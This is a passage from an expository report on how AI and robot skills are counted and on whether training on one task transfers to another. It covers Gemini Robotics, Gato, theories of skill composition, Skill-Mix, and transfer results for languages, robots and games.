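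An average success rate can be hard to turn into a count of skills. In *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), one robot model attempted 100 tasks and succeeded in 27.2% of its attempts. It might have done about 27 tasks perfectly and failed the rest, or it might have managed each task about a quarter of the time. If a task counts as a skill when the robot succeeds in at least half of its attempts, the model would have about 27 skills in the first case and none in the second.

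### Five skills or five hundred

The number of skills a robot has depends on how they are counted. Suppose a household robot can make five movements (pick up, push, turn over, wipe and hand to a person) with each of 20 objects, in any of five places, such as on a table or on the floor. Counting only the movements gives 5 skills. Counting each movement with each object separately gives 5 × 20 = 100, and also separating the places gives 5 × 20 × 5 = 500.

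Now suppose it succeeds in 95% of attempts with ten of the objects, which are rigid, and in 60% with the other ten, which are soft or slippery. Each movement then has an average success rate of 77.5%. The number of skills depends on both the division and the threshold:

| Required success rate | Counting 5 movements | Counting 500 combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 500 |
| 90% | 0 | 250 |

With the stricter threshold, the robot has no skills if each movement counts as one skill, but 250 if each combination of movement and object does. Every movement falls below the threshold because poor results with slippery objects lower its average, while half of the combinations pass. A developer who wants a large total can therefore divide skills finely, although a count of zero is equally defensible.

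In real results, the number of skills also depends on the threshold and on how tasks are grouped. Before version 2.5, Google published success rates for Gemini Robotics 2 on 11 kinds of task, which Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* lists. All 11 pass a threshold of 30%, six pass 50%, four pass 75% and only one, unscrewing a light bulb, passes 90%, with a rate of 92%. The robot screwed a bulb in only 36% of the time. Counted as one skill, with equal weight, the two tasks average 64% and pass the 50% threshold, even though changing a bulb includes screwing in a new one, which the robot usually fails to do.

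The right threshold depends on the use. A 60% success rate may be fine for tidying toys if the robot detects its failures and tries again. In the factory test, 96% means one failure in 25, and a reader quoted by 智东西 objected that the remaining 4% is what matters on an assembly line. One advantage of the Mercedes figure over the total of 200 is that it comes with a specific job and a measured success rate.

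Dividing skills finely is sometimes useful. If the household robot had practised only 50 of its 500 combinations and could do the other 450 straight away, that would be evidence of compositional generalization, which means doing a new task by combining known skills in a new way. If it had practised all 500, the total would mainly show how much its makers had spent on data. A count is therefore useful only if it includes both the number of tasks in training and the number the system can do, and if the way of dividing tasks was fixed before the test.

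### One model, a family of models, or a product

A count also depends on what is taken to be the system. Three arrangements are common, and all of them can carry a single brand name:

- One model does everything with the same weights, as Gato did.
- A family consists of several models that a developer made by fine-tuning copies of one base model. The copies begin with the same knowledge, but nothing that one learns afterwards reaches the others.
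- A product may send each request to whichever model suits it, or let a model call other programs as tools. The user sees one system, however many sets of weights are at work.

*Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* also describes a bank of robot models, each trained on some of the 100 tasks, which is a small real counterpart to the earlier example of a switch with 600 specialists. The researchers used earlier test results to assign each task to a model, and fixed the assignments before the final evaluation. The bank succeeded in 40.6% of attempts, compared with 27.2% for the single shared model. Specialization was only part of the reason, since the researchers also chose the best saved versions and adjusted how each model ran. Still, a model trained on just 12 of the tasks beat the shared model on those 12. The bank is the better product, but only the shared model can show transfer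 between tasks.

*Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a planner with nine billion weights that learned from specialist planners for two simulated robot environments and could outperform them. The planner looks at camera images, reasons about the next step and calls a tool, and other software moves the robot. One set of weights has therefore replaced several only in the planning part of a larger system.

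### Does any single model talk, play and handle objects?

Gato could do all three in 2022, though it was poor at conversation. Google has since made far better systems for each, and its documents show how it divides the work among them.

The first robot models in this line, described in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), were two versions of Gemini 2.0, the company's general model at the time. One reasoned about space and objects, and the other produced movements. The next generation kept this division. Google DeepMind (2025) explains that the reasoning model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, gives the action model an instruction in ordinary language for each step. The action model carries it out and can also describe its reasoning in words. According to Google DeepMind's product page, *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, the action model outputs both text and actions, so one set of weights both wrote sentences and moved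 arms. Describing the next step of a sorting job is much narrower than open conversation, but this model is closer to Gato's arrangement than the others in the line are.

In July 2026 the family grew to three models. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces an action model, a reasoning model and a smaller action model that runs on the robot's own computer. The reasoning model talks with people, plans the steps, passes them to the action model and checks on progress. The three models don't all come from the same base. Google made the reasoning model from Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model, by adding training data about the physical world, and it outputs only text (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026). Google built the smaller action model from Gemma, a separate line of compact models, and it outputs only numbers for the robot's joints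 (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2*, 2026).

Within the family, a single set of weights has also controlled a range of bodies that is wide by robotics standards. Infobae's *Google presenta una IA para que robots humanoides aprendan a dominar todo* (2026) reports that one saved version of the main action model controlled both a walking humanoid with five-fingered hands and a pair of fixed arms with two-fingered grippers.

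The robot in the Mercedes-Benz plants used one model to follow the workflow and another to move its arms and hands. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026) also reports that Gemini 4 Argon, Google's newest general model, supervises the robot's decisions. When a technician speaks to the robot and it fills a tray, at least two sets of weights are involved.

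Conversation and game playing are easier to combine. SIMA 2, a version of Gemini trained to play 3D games with a keyboard and mouse, can discuss what it is doing while it plays. General models can now play games without a specially trained version. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* describes four agents running on Gemini 4 Argon that finished Minecraft in about 27 hours. They split up the work, warned each other of danger through the in-game chat and died 605 times. They played by writing 2,783 programs for Mineflayer, a software library that moves a character on command. Luo and colleagues count this as play through a simplified interface, since the agents never had to steer with a mouse or work out from the screen where a tree was. Other companies' models also combine the two abilities. Luo and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra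 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 have attempted unfamiliar games and built new ones.

Robots are harder to include partly because they must respond quickly. Luo and colleagues cite a test on four sets of games in which GPT-5.6 Sol, a large general model from OpenAI, averaged 52.1 points when each game paused to let it think, but only 17.6 when the games kept running. A much smaller network trained for games dropped only from 33.9 to 29.5, so it outscored the larger model when the games didn't pause. In a similar test, a later OpenAI model took about 19 seconds per response, which is too slow to catch a falling cup. Reed and colleagues kept Gato small so that it could respond quickly enough, and many developers now pair a large, slow planner with a small, fast controller.

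This is an engineering reason for separate models. It doesn't show that one network couldn't learn all three kinds of work, and faster chips could make the division unnecessary. Google's documents describe no current model that converses, plays games and moves robots with the same weights. Apple's Generalist Embodied Agent of 2024 played video games and controlled robots with one network, but the robots were simulated. Luo and colleagues still use Gato as their example of a single network that covers Atari, robotics and language.

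| System | Conversation | Games | Robot control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gato (2022) | Yes, poorly | Yes | Yes |
| SIMA 2 (2025) | Yes | Yes, with keyboard and mouse | No |
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 (2025) | Describes its own steps | None reported | Yes |
| Gemini Robotics ER 2 (2026) | Yes | None reported | Plans, while another model moves the robot |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 (2026) | No text output | None reported | Yes |
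| Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | Yes | Yes, by writing programs | Supervises, while another model moves the robot |

A total for "Gemini" that added up chat, Minecraft and 200 robot tasks would count skills across a range of products that do not all run on one network. Training a robot model to kit trays of car parts does not change the weights of the model that plays Minecraft. One model can affect another only through the base models and data they share, or through developers who apply what they learned from one to the next.

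## Theories of how skills accumulate and combine

A network may gain skills one at a time, each useful only for the kind of text that requires it, or it may learn to combine its skills, so that each new one multiplies what it can do. Two theories published in 2023 develop these possibilities for language models. Both start from scaling laws, the finding that a model's average loss on new text falls smoothly and predictably as developers enlarge the model and its training data.

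### Separate skills, learned in order of use

Although the average falls smoothly, a single ability, such as adding large numbers, can appear abruptly at a certain size. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, explained both facts with three assumptions:

- Knowledge and skills come in indivisible units, or "quanta", and a network has either learned a given unit or not.
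- Some units reduce the loss more than others, and a network learns the most useful ones first.
- The use of the units follows a power law, so ordinary text calls for a few of them constantly and for most of them rarely.

To see how these assumptions produce a smooth curve, rank the skills from most to least used. The probability that a randomly chosen prediction calls for the k-th skill is

$$p_k = C\,k^{-(a+1)}$$

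Here a is a positive number that sets how fast use falls down the list, and C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose each prediction needs exactly one skill, and lacking that skill adds a fixed amount d to the loss. A network that has learned the first n skills then pays this penalty only when a prediction needs one of the others:

$$R(n) = d\sum_{k>n} p_k \;\approx\; dC\int_n^{\infty} k^{-(a+1)}\,dk \;=\; \frac{dC}{a}\,n^{-a}$$

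R is the remaining loss that further skills could still remove. If a = 0.5, R falls as one over the square root of n, so each halving requires four times as many skills, going from 100 to 400 and then to 1,600. The amount of data needed grows even faster. The 400th skill comes up an eighth as often as the 100th, so if every skill takes the same number of examples to learn, the network needs eight times as much text to learn it.

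Real language models improve much more slowly. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 across six sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models (a seventh, larger one did not fit the curve). If each skill uses the same number of weights, halving the remaining loss at that rate takes about 4,200 times as many skills.

In this theory, a network that seems general has simply gotten far down the list of skills. The skills are independent, so learning one does not make the next easier. That places the theory near the narrow end of the scale, though a single skill can still be quite broad. For example, the researchers found that a small Pythia model had a skill for continuing numerical sequences, which works for many different numbers.

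The researchers first tested the idea on artificial data with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network had to determine whether the number of 1s in three particular positions of a 100-digit string was odd or even. Some subtasks came up far more often than others. Networks learned each subtask abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. This shows that the mechanism can work, but on data the researchers had built to suit it.

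The evidence from real text is weaker. On most tokens, Pythia's loss fell at several model sizes rather than all at once. The theory can account for this if most predictions use several skills, but Michaud and colleagues concede that a smooth process without discrete units may be the simpler explanation. They also clustered 10,000 tokens by which weights each token would change in training, on the assumption that tokens with similar effects rely on the same skill. On a logarithmic plot, cluster size fell with rank at a slope of about −1.24, against a prediction of −1.08. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is consistent with the theory, but also with any slope from −1.04 to −1.44. Halving the loss would take 33 million times as many skills at the first of those slopes and about five times as many at the second.

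According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts the effect of extra weights well but usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with extra training steps. The paper's own Domino model, in which some skills start to develop only when others are complete, seems to fit published results better, although it also fails in some cases. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the original derivation to training with limited text. Training on the same text again supplies no new rare skills, so adding weights helps less when fresh data runs out.

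### Why combinations might come almost free

In the derivation above, each prediction needs one skill, but *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) assumes that understanding a passage usually takes several at once. It uses a classic example: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To understand this sentence, a reader has to resolve the pronoun "they", follow the causal link and know something about councils and protests.

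Arora and Goyal's theory assumes that each passage calls for a fixed number of skills drawn at random from a long list, and that the share of passages a model misunderstands follows its avoidable loss, the loss left after subtracting the natural unpredictability of language. Because skills are mixed at random across passages, there is a limit to how heavily errors can concentrate on particular skills. Arora and Goyal prove guarantees of the form "for at least 80% of skills, errors affect at most 16% of the passages that use them", however the errors are distributed.

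The same reasoning extends to combinations of skills. Suppose a model misunderstands 5% of passages. If we join the passages two at a time, about 10% of the joined passages will contain an error. Each joined passage also contains twice as many skills, which we can treat as random pairs. The model therefore has the same guarantee for pairs of skills as a model with a 10% error rate has for single skills. In the scaling law that Arora and Goyal use, making a model and its data ten times larger roughly halves the avoidable loss. Each tenfold increase should then at least double the number of skills that the model can combine at a given level of competence.

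This matters because the number of combinations quickly outgrows any possible training. A list of 1,000 skills contains

$$\frac{1000 \times 999 \times 998}{6} = 166{,}167{,}000$$

different triples, and a person who practised one every minute without a break would need 316 years to finish. Anyone who is competent at most of the triples must have practised some and worked out the rest. For a language model, triples are not quite enough to make the point, since its training text may run to tens of billions of sentences and could include a great many of them by accident. But the same 1,000 skills form more than 8 trillion sets of five. Arora and Goyal's own example has 10,000 skills and a model that handles them singly after training on 10 billion tokens. After three tenfold enlargements, it should handle most sets of eight, of which there are about 10²⁷, while its training data contains only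 10¹³ tokens.

Much of this conclusion comes from the premises. Scaling laws describe loss on new text. If new text mixes skills at random, a low loss already implies success with unfamiliar mixtures. The theory shows how much follows from that, but it doesn't explain how a network combines skills. Its guarantees cover only text like the model's training data, and they allow for some skills and combinations that the model never learns.

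### Skill-Mix

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) describes a test based on the theory. It uses 101 language skills, such as metaphor, red herring and statistical syllogism, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and duelling. A program picks a topic and k skills at random, and the model has to write a passage about the topic that shows all the skills in at most k − 1 sentences. The researchers tried it themselves with four skills and took more than seven minutes per question on average.

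A second language model marked the answers. An answer got full marks only if it showed every skill, stayed on topic, made sense and was short enough. Each model wrote three answers to each question, and only the best one counted, which makes the scores somewhat generous.

One could object that the grader is too lenient or that the skills are too common. Yu and colleagues checked for both problems by using two graders and making the test harsher. In one harsher version, a skill earned no point if the answer named it. The harshest version also left out 17 skills that are common in web text.

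| Model and version of the test | 2 skills | 3 skills | 4 skills | 5 skills | 6 skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, marked by GPT-4 | 94% | 68% | 52% | 36% | 29% |
| GPT-4, marked by Llama 2 | 90% | 87% | 57% | 63% | 27% |
| GPT-4, no point for naming a skill | 91% | 63% | 45% | 24% | 19% |
| GPT-4, harshest version | 95% | 66% | 48% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, marked by GPT-4 | 53% | 20% | 8% | 4% | not tested |
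| GPT-3.5, harshest version | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights), marked by GPT-4 | 28% | 2% | 0% | not tested | not tested |
| Llama 2 (70 billion weights), marked by Llama 2 | 90% | 47% | 40% | 13% | not tested |

The objection about graders is clearly right for Llama 2, which marked generously and favoured its own family of models. GPT-4 was stricter, but it showed a smaller bias of the same kind and was marking its own answers. Human graders might not have settled the matter, because five language researchers who marked a sample differed from each other by more than their average differed from GPT-4's marks.

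The objection about common skills applies mainly to long combinations. In the harshest version, GPT-4's score barely changed for two to four skills but fell from 36% to 12% for five. GPT-3.5 lost nearly all of its score on combinations of more than two skills. GPT-4 could therefore combine a few less common skills, but a good part of its apparent success with five or six depended on easy skills or on naming the skill.

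Even a 12% success rate on combinations of five skills and a topic may be enough to show that GPT-4 wasn't just repeating its training text. Yu and colleagues estimated how often the remaining skills and topics occur in RedPajama, a large open collection of text. If they occur independently, at most about 7% of these combinations could appear in the collection, so more than a third of GPT-4's successes must have been new combinations. With six skills, at most about 0.1% could appear and GPT-4 succeeded on 8%, so nearly all its successes must have been new. The estimate is uncertain because the researchers checked independence only for pairs of skills and had to use RedPajama in place of GPT-4's real training data, which is secret.

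Skill-Mix also gave some evidence of narrow training. Falcon-180B ranked above the largest Llama 2 model on a popular leaderboard but was worse at combining skills. Yu and colleagues suspect that developers of such models trained them on material resembling the leaderboard's tests.

All these models date from 2023. Their scores support the idea that stronger models can combine more skills, but the skills in a Skill-Mix answer don't depend on one another. A metaphor in the first sentence doesn't have to be right for the syllogism in the second to work. In most practical jobs, by contrast, each step depends on the one before.

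### What an agent must learn to reach distant goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what an agent must have learned if it can reliably reach goals that take several steps. They proved that it must contain a world model, which here means an estimate of how likely each action is to lead from one situation to another. The theorem rests on these assumptions:

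- The environment has a finite number of states, and it is possible to get from any state to any other. Its rules never change.
- The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose its actions at random.
- The agent is competent at every goal made of up to n sub-goals in sequence, including goals of the form "do this or that". Competent means that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

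If P is the true probability that an action leads to a particular state, it is possible to work out an estimate of P from the agent's choices alone, with an error no greater than

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If an event has a probability of 0.5 and an agent's success rate is at least 90% of the best possible, the estimate will be within 0.11 of the truth when the agent can handle goals with 51 sub-goals. With 501 sub-goals, it will be within 0.03.

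The proof relies on either-or goals. Imagine a button that sometimes opens a door. We offer the agent two ways to succeed: the door opens at most 60 times in 100 presses, or it opens more than 60 times. A competent agent pursues the more likely one, so its choice shows roughly whether the probability of the door opening is above or below 60%. Repeating this with other thresholds narrows the range.

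An agent that pursues only immediate goals needs no such model. Richens and colleagues proved this separately by constructing one that makes the best possible choice for every such goal, although the probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices.

They also tried the method on an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption that agents are competent at every goal. The method still recovered a fairly accurate world model, and the accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

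The theorem counts against one version of the narrow-competence view, in which an agent reaches many distant goals through a large stock of unrelated reflexes. Gato was not trained to predict the next screen, but if a system like it could reach a wide range of distant goals in a game, its choices would have to contain the information needed to make that prediction. The proof requires competence at only a small set of well-chosen goals, and the model of the environment contained in the agent's choices is in principle enough to plan for any other goal there.

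The theorem applies only to tasks in the same environment. In a system that switches between 600 agents, each with a good model of its own game, every agent would satisfy the theorem, but the system would still be unable to play a 601st game. The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan, and it gives no method for training an agent to become this competent. It doesn't cover agents that see only part of their surroundings, as most robots do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses that case.

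### Matching patterns instead of composing

The theorem applies only to agents that are already good at long tasks. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested whether the language models of the time were good at such tasks, using multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. Each task breaks down into simple steps that build on the results of earlier ones. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly only 59% of the time.

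More training solved only part of the problem. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, it was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had been trained on, but its accuracy collapsed on larger ones. Training it to write out every step gave the same result, as did a much longer training run that cost $50,000.

Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models matched pieces of a problem to pieces they had seen before. The partial calculations needed for a test problem had appeared in the training data much more often when a model solved the problem than when it failed. Models also learned shortcuts, such as getting the last digit of a product from the last digits of the two numbers. In one set of multiplications of a size missing from training, 82.3% of the correct answers had at least one mistake in the written working, so the model can't have reached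 them by following its own steps. This evidence is suggestive, but much of it is correlational. The researchers had no access to the models' internal activity, so they couldn't observe the matching directly.

They also argued that long calculations are bound to fail because errors compound. If each step is right 99% of the time and no error is corrected, a 100-step calculation is right only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it is right 90% of the time. Like most of Marcus's examples, this argument concerns reliability more than the ability to compose. It also depends on errors being hard to recover from, and a model that checks its work can correct them.

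### Does reinforcement learning teach composition?

Since *Faith and Fate*, reinforcement learning has become a central method for improving reasoning in language models. Researchers have therefore asked whether it can teach a model to chain two skills the model already has, and their results conflict.

Some results are encouraging. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used small functions that alter a string of characters. Reinforcement learning taught models to apply one function to the output of another, according to *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026). *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 3 × 5 + 7 for 22. After training, models could handle more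 numbers than they had practised with, and calculations structured in ways they had never seen. They mastered calculations that split into two balanced halves before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable when the nesting was on the right, as in 20 − (12 ÷ (1 + 3)).

Other results point the opposite way. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills often brought accuracy on those skills above 69%, but that models nearly always failed when a problem required two of them together. The exceptions involved skills that were conceptually close. *Select and Improve* (2026) suggests a possible reason. It trained models first on worked examples, then with reinforcement learning on problems with three to five linked parts. The models improved a lot on these longer problems if the worked examples included some two-part problems, but otherwise did not improve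 at all, even though they had every individual skill. The paper acknowledges that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' finding.

He and colleagues made the most direct comparison by training one copy of a model on single steps and another on whole chains. A single step might insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A chain might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Both copies trained on short problems for the same number of training steps and then attempted longer ones.

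Training on chains of steps improved performance on chains and generally preserved or improved performance on single steps, while training on single steps usually improved those steps but did little for chains. The gap between the two kinds of training was modest when a chain repeated one operation, wider when it alternated between inserting and deleting, and widest when the model had to work out several branches and merge them. On the branching task, all versions did the individual steps almost perfectly. But as whole problems grew longer, the accuracy of the version trained on single steps fell to almost zero. The version trained on whole problems did much better, though its accuracy also declined sharply.

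He and colleagues give two reasons. Small errors add up over a chain of steps, as *Faith and Fate* had already argued, and a chain produces intermediate states that a model may never encounter when it is trained on each step separately. The second reason helps explain why a model can have all the necessary skills and still fail to connect them.

Combining skills seems to be partly a separate skill, and a little practice can improve it considerably. In *Composition-RL* (2026), models trained on pairs of linked problems became much better at chains of three. A model with 4 billion weights reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and one with 30 billion reached 78%, compared with 58%. The same training also improved scores on standard tests, whose problems are not linked.

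That is more than we would expect from the quantization model if every chain were a separate item on the list. But learning the individual skills was not always enough, since several of these models needed practice at combining them. The tests also mostly used longer or rearranged versions of a familiar kind of problem. He and colleagues tested models with only 4 to 8 billion weights. On practical tasks, in which a model calls a series of software tools, they found only preliminary evidence of the same gap between performance on single steps and on chains.

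## Does learning one skill help another? Experiments with joint training

The pairs and chains of problems in *Composition-RL* were close relatives. To find out whether one skill helps a different one, researchers train the same kind of network twice, once on several tasks together and once on a single task, and compare the results on that task:

$$\text{transfer gain} = \text{score after joint training} - \text{score after separate training}$$

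Suppose a robot trained only to fold towels succeeds in 60% of attempts, and one trained to fold towels and stack plates succeeds in 66% of its attempts to fold towels. The transfer gain is 6 percentage points. A negative gain means the tasks interfere. For the imaginary switch with 600 specialists, the gain is exactly zero on every task.

The subtraction is easy, but the two networks can't be equal in every respect. The joint network has more to learn, so it needs either more data in total or less data per task. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, compared networks trained on one language with networks trained on an even mix of two. Their transfer score is

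$$\frac{2d-b}{d}$$

Here d is the 42 billion tokens the single-language network trained on, and b is the number of tokens the bilingual network needed to predict that language equally well. Only half of those b tokens are in that language. A score of 0 means the other language neither helped nor harmed.

Say the bilingual network needs 63 billion tokens, for a score of (84 − 63)/42 = 0.5. Even if all the networks are the same size, the sign of the transfer gain depends on what the comparison keeps equal:

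| Kept equal | Comparison | Transfer gain |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the target language | Each network has read 31.5 billion tokens of it | Positive |
| Computing per network | Each network has processed 42 billion tokens of any kind | Negative |
| Computing for both languages | One bilingual network on 84 billion tokens, against two single-language networks on 42 billion each | Positive, if both languages benefit |

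With equal computing per network, the bilingual network reads only 21 billion tokens of the target language, fewer than a single-language network does, and training on the other language makes up for only part of the difference. Two single-language networks together have twice as many weights as the bilingual one. A bilingual network of double the size would probably do better still.

### Languages in a network of fixed size

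Most of the real scores were below 0.5. Across pairs drawn from 38 languages, the average was −0.23 for pairs that share a script and −0.39 for pairs that don't, so one language typically interfered with learning the other. Longpre and colleagues measured 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results.

Close relatives such as Spanish and Portuguese helped each other. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, while Urdu and Pashto interfered with every language in the comparison. Between unrelated languages, help often went only one way. Sharing a script mattered more than belonging to the same family. The researchers take this as a sign that much of the transfer comes from shared word pieces rather than deeper similarities of grammar or meaning.

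Adding many languages to one network causes a problem that researchers call the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues fitted this formula for the loss on each language:

$$L = L_{\infty} + A\,\frac{K^{0.11}}{N^{\alpha}} + B\,\frac{K^{-0.04}}{D^{\beta}}$$

K is the number of languages, N the number of weights and D the amount of text per language. L∞ is the natural unpredictability of language, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. The middle term is the loss from having too few weights, and it grows as languages are added because they share the same weights. The last term is the loss from having too little text, and it shrinks as languages are added because training on one improves predictions in others. Going from 1 language to 50, with the same number of weights and the same amount of text per language, raises the middle term by 54% and lowers the last term by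 14%.

When the researchers instead fixed the total amount of text, so that each new language also took text away from the others, the loss per language rose steadily as they added languages. The increase was smaller in larger networks.

The formula can also be used to estimate how much more weight and text a network needs to avoid the loss. To cover four times as many languages equally well, it needs 1.4 times the weights and 2.74 times the text, whereas four separate networks would need four times as much of both. By this estimate, the languages do help each other, since joint training saves 65% of the weights and about a third of the text. But the computing needed for training depends on the product of the two, and 1.4 × 2.74 is 3.84, so joint training saves only 4% of the computing.

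Longpre and colleagues also took a network already trained on many languages and continued training it on only one. At first it did better than a network trained only on that language from scratch, but the latter overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The earlier training on other languages therefore gave an advantage that disappeared with enough text in the target language.

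### Robots that share their recordings

Robotics has far less data than language research, so pooling it is attractive. *Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) combined 60 datasets from 34 laboratories, with more than a million recorded movements by 22 types of robot. The pooled data covers 527 skills, but most are forms of picking things up and putting them down.

The experiments used recordings from nine types of robot arm. RT-1 is a network with 35 million weights, and RT-1-X is the same network trained on the pooled data. On five robots with small datasets, RT-1-X had an average success rate 50% higher, in relative terms, than RT-1 trained on each robot's own data. Where a robot already had plenty of data, pooling did harm:

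| Robot and place of test | RT-1, own data | RT-1-X, pooled data | Transfer gain | RT-2-X, pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm, Stanford | 40% | 27% | −13 | 50% |
| WidowX arm, Berkeley | 30% | 27% | −3 | 30% |
| Google's robot | 92% | 73% | −19 | 91% |

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that RT-1-X was too small to learn well from so much varied data. RT-2-X recovered the lost performance, but it has 55 billion weights, roughly 1,500 times as many as RT-1-X, and was trained on web images and text before any robot data. Its scores therefore can't show how much pooling alone contributed.

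A fairer comparison is between RT-2-X and RT-2, which has the same size and web training but whose robot data came only from the Google robot. The team tested both models on the Google robot, using tasks that appeared in recordings of the WidowX arm but not in the Google robot's own. RT-2 succeeded in 27.3% of attempts and RT-2-X in 75.8%. When the team removed the dataset that contained those tasks, RT-2-X fell to 42.8%, so most of the gain came from recordings of a different arm doing the same tasks. The pooled data made almost no difference on another test, with unfamiliar objects, backgrounds and rooms, where RT-2 scored 62% and RT-2-X 61%.

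Operators can easily bias robot trials, for example by placing a cup slightly more helpfully for a system they favour. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), by a team at the Toyota Research Institute, describes unusually strict precautions against this. The trials switched between networks in random order, and operators did not know which one was controlling the arm. An image overlaid on the camera view helped them return objects to the same positions. The team ran each network 50 times on a real task and usually 200 times on a simulated one, and counted a difference only if it passed a statistical test.

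The joint network trained on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including the institute's own recordings of more than 500 tasks. The team compared it with specialist networks, each trained from scratch on one task. It first tested the joint network without further training, on tasks from its training data. In eight comparisons on real robots, the joint network was clearly worse than the specialist in three and clearly better in none, with no clear difference in the other five. On 16 simulated tasks, it was better on three and worse on four. The gain from joint training was therefore about zero or slightly negative when a single set of weights was used for all tasks. However, the team later found an error in how it had scaled the training data, which may have lowered this network's performance.

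Fine-tuning the joint network on demonstrations of a single task changed the result. The network then did better than the specialist on two of three real tasks and three of 16 simulated ones, and worse on one. In simulated conditions that differed from the training data, it did better on ten of 16 tasks and worse on one.

The benefit was clearest on new tasks. In simulation, the fine-tuned network needed less than 30% as many demonstrations as a specialist to perform equally well. In a real-world test of setting a breakfast table, a specialist trained on all the demonstrations never finished the task, while a joint network fine-tuned on 15% of them did better. Including more tasks in the first stage of training also helped, especially when there were few demonstrations of the new task.

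Learning a new task from fewer examples is one sign of generality, and the Toyota results are good evidence of it, at least among tasks for similar robot arms. However, each fine-tuned copy is again specialized for one task, so a robot that had to do all these tasks well would need either a separate copy for each or a better joint network. The statistics also account only for chance variation between individual attempts. The tests can't measure how much the results would have differed with a second training run.

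### One network against a specialist for each game

*D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compared a network trained jointly on a large collection of games with specialists that each learned from one game. Their task was narrower than playing. They had to work out which keys and mouse movements a player had used from a recording of the game. Unlike a player, these networks can look a tenth of a second ahead in the recording. Their labels turn ordinary gameplay videos into training data for other networks.

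| Game | Specialist, key presses correct | Generalist, key presses correct | Transfer gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brotato | 28.8% | 86.4% | +57.6 |
| GTA V | 58.1% | 69.8% | +11.7 |
| Apex Legends | 67.5% | 76.6% | +9.1 |
| Minecraft | 53.5% | 61.0% | +7.4 |
| Stardew Valley | 69.4% | 74.4% | +5.0 |
| Core Keeper | 69.4% | 70.0% | +0.6 |

The average gain is 15 points, but it drops to 7 without Brotato, where the specialist did remarkably badly. Computer games share a keyboard and many conventions, such as using the same four keys to walk, so there is plenty to transfer. The generalist also had much more data in total.

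The generalist's advantage was less consistent on two games outside its training data. In *Ogu and the Secret Forest*, it got 28% of key presses right without training on the game, against 12% for a specialist trained on it. In *Battlefield 6*, the generalist got 48% without training on the game and 59% after fine-tuning, against 62% for the specialist. The paper's table puts the specialist four points ahead, although its text describes the result as a match or a slight win for the generalist.

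*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model by having it play text games against itself and rewarding the winning side. One copy learned noughts and crosses, a tiny version of poker and a negotiation game together, while three specialists learned one game each. Each trained for 400 steps. Against a fixed opponent, the joint copy scored 5.4 points higher than the specialist at poker, but 2.3 points lower at noughts and crosses and 5.9 lower at negotiation. Using the matching specialist for each game would have won 48.1% of games on average, compared with 47.1% for the joint copy. On three games that none of them had practised, the joint copy beat every specialist, but never by more than 3.5 points over the best one.

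### From games to mathematics

If training on one robot arm or computer game improves performance on another, the system could still be a collection of narrow competences with some shared parts. Help between distant subjects would be harder to explain that way, so Liu and colleagues also tested their game-trained models on eight sets of questions, mostly in mathematics, that were unrelated to the games. For these tests, the baseline is the same model before game training.

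| Model | Before | After copying expert games | After self-play | Gain from self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% | +10.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% | +10.1 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% | +8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% | +2.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% | +1.4 |

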